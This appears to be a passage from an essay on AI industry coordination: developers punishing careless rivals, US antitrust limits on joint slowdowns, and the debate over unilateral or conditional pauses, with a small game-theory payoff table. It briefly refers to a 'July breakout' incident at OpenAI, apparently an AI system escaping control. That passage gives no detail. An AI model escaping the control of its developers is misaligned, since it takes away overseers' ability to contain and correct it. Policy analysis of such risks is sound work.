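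Developers have been willing to exclude one another over commercial rules. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. It showed that it could exclude a rival at short notice, but OpenAI's alleged offence did not involve neglecting safety.

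In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a public safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI on social media, and one called the omission reckless. xAI published a report the next month. The criticism may have prompted it, but xAI may have been planning to publish anyway. The critics were also speaking for themselves, so their employers risked little.

Amodei also puts pressure on rivals by sending recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. A company that lacks a responsible practice loses recruits and learns the reason. Amodei writes that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and that the pressure is stronger when it comes from the leading company. Sending recruits requires almost nothing of Anthropic, so rivals can expect it to continue. But recruits may exaggerate. Zvi points out that a candidate who wants to fit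 in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, which could mislead other companies about what recruits value. A company that secretly breaks a safety standard also avoids losing recruits over it, because they don't know about it.

OpenAI's rivals could easily have blamed it for the July breakout. In his essay, Amodei instead urged every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to them, and acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. This leniency was probably sensible if OpenAI had not meant to break any standard, and it made the essay easier for Altman to endorse. But the essay gave rivals no evidence that Anthropic punishes carelessness.

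Amodei is much harsher towards Chinese developers, but his proposals do not amount to deterrence. He wants to restrict their access to advanced chips and stop them from training on the outputs of American models. A Chinese company would face these restrictions however carefully it tested its models, so they may slow it down but give it no reason to be careful. Amodei also welcomes the US government's agreement with China on an incident hotline. The hotline might do more for assurance, because either side could explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

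No developer in these cases accepted a serious loss to punish a rival for cutting corners. Some retaliation may never become public. For example, a company could quietly stop sharing safety research with a careless rival, but other rivals would then learn nothing from it.

### What antitrust law allows

Developers that wanted to punish a rival together would run into antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

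An agreement between developers to slow down is legally risky because a court could see it as a limit on output, one of the classic per se antitrust offences. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that companies that promise to slow down together are in more danger than companies that invest jointly in safety research and set their own timetables. A good motive may not protect an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

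Developers that punish a rival jointly also risk taking part in an illegal boycott. In the 1930s a group of American dress designers and manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They ran their own tribunals to decide what counted as a copy and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, holding that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was also illegal. Courts have since become more willing to consider the reasons for a boycott, but they remain strict when its members have market power or control something that competitors need. The leading AI developers could well fall into that category if they jointly denied a careless rival computing power or research.

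A developer has much more freedom to retaliate alone, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. It can usually stop working with a rival or publish evidence of the rival's conduct, if it decides to independently. Competitors may also generally lobby the government together. The law thus favours retaliation by single companies and appeals to a regulator, and makes an organisation like the nuclear industry's institute harder to build.

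Holland & Knight says existing antitrust exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei has suggested that the government could mediate between the companies or waive the antitrust rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. That is true of measures OpenAI takes alone, but a binding pact with Anthropic might need one.

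### The dispute over pausing alone

If companies cannot safely agree to slow down, one of them could stop first and see whether the others follow. In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a version of this idea in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop regardless of what others do, and that employees should resign and warn the public.

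Alexander's Plan A is a verified joint pause with China. In March, he published a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, whose sensible character wants such a pause and keeps explaining that this does not mean pausing alone. But Alexander doubts that a joint pause will happen and wants to preserve a fallback, Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the companies most concerned with alignment build as long a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously powerful, they pause together and work on making one system safe, which they release at the last moment before the others catch up. If those companies stop now, or lose their most worried employees, the lead goes to companies that care less.

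Plan C puts off joint restraint until the end of the race, when threats of retaliation are, in theory, weakest. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a different objection, which is that each company can believe it is the good one and should therefore hurry. He holds Alexander to a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A race in which every developer trusts only itself violates that principle. Tan's saviour premium is the same incentive to hurry.

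The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of the proposal. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one leading developer announces that it has stopped capabilities research, defining the pause to suit its own teams. The developer moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if its rivals do not pause as well.

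The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why the condition matters. Suppose both developers are racing, the discount factor is 0.9, and one of them pauses. If the pause will end after one round unless the rival joins, the rival gets 32 in total by joining in the next round and 14 by racing on. If the developer has stopped for good, the rival still gets 32 by joining, but 50 by racing on. The rival therefore has a reason to join only if the pause is conditional. In an assurance game, the rival would want to join in either case, so part of the dispute depends on which game the companies are playing.

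The condition also makes it less risky to go first. With the same numbers, the developer that pauses does better than by racing if the chance that its rival will join is above these levels:

| Rounds before the rival would join | Pause that ends if the rival does not join | Permanent stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 37% |
| 3 | 19% | 46% |
| 6 | 44% | 63% |

A developer loses little from a short trial, but the advantage shrinks if the developer has to wait a long time for an answer. The calculation includes only the developer's own payoffs and leaves out the chance that the rival wins the race during the pause.

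Irving doubts that the game theory will be so simple in practice. To keep a promise to pause if others do, a company's managers must decide whether rivals are really holding back, using ambiguous evidence about what those rivals intend. Irving observes that companies tend not to act on such evidence, which is a reason to doubt some people's assumption that a company will make this promise more readily than it will agree to pause outright. If he is right, any reputation for conditional retaliation has the same problem, because a developer must make the same judgement before it punishes anyone. Both OpenAI's 2025 rule and Anthropic's 2026 promise require such a judgement.

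Zvi replied to Alexander on both moral and practical grounds. He argues that people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue, and that the likelihood of someone else building it is not a good enough reason. He accepts Alexander's strongest point, that it makes sense to work for a global pause while preparing for its failure. But he thinks that moderate calls to stop probably help both plans, and that people who resign from leading companies while raising the alarm clearly achieve something. His view gets some support from events in September, when the industry's leaders called for a slowdown within days of the widely noticed resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

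He reports that Alexander gives a really good version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of only 6 to 12 months.

Lifland wants the United States to try a conditional pause with China. It would stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The United States might give up less of its lead this way than many people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would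 have less to copy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a comparable lead over the other.

In November, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi asked him whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Hassabis had answered much the same question in January. Without an answer from Amodei, a rival considering a pause could not tell whether Anthropic would join it.
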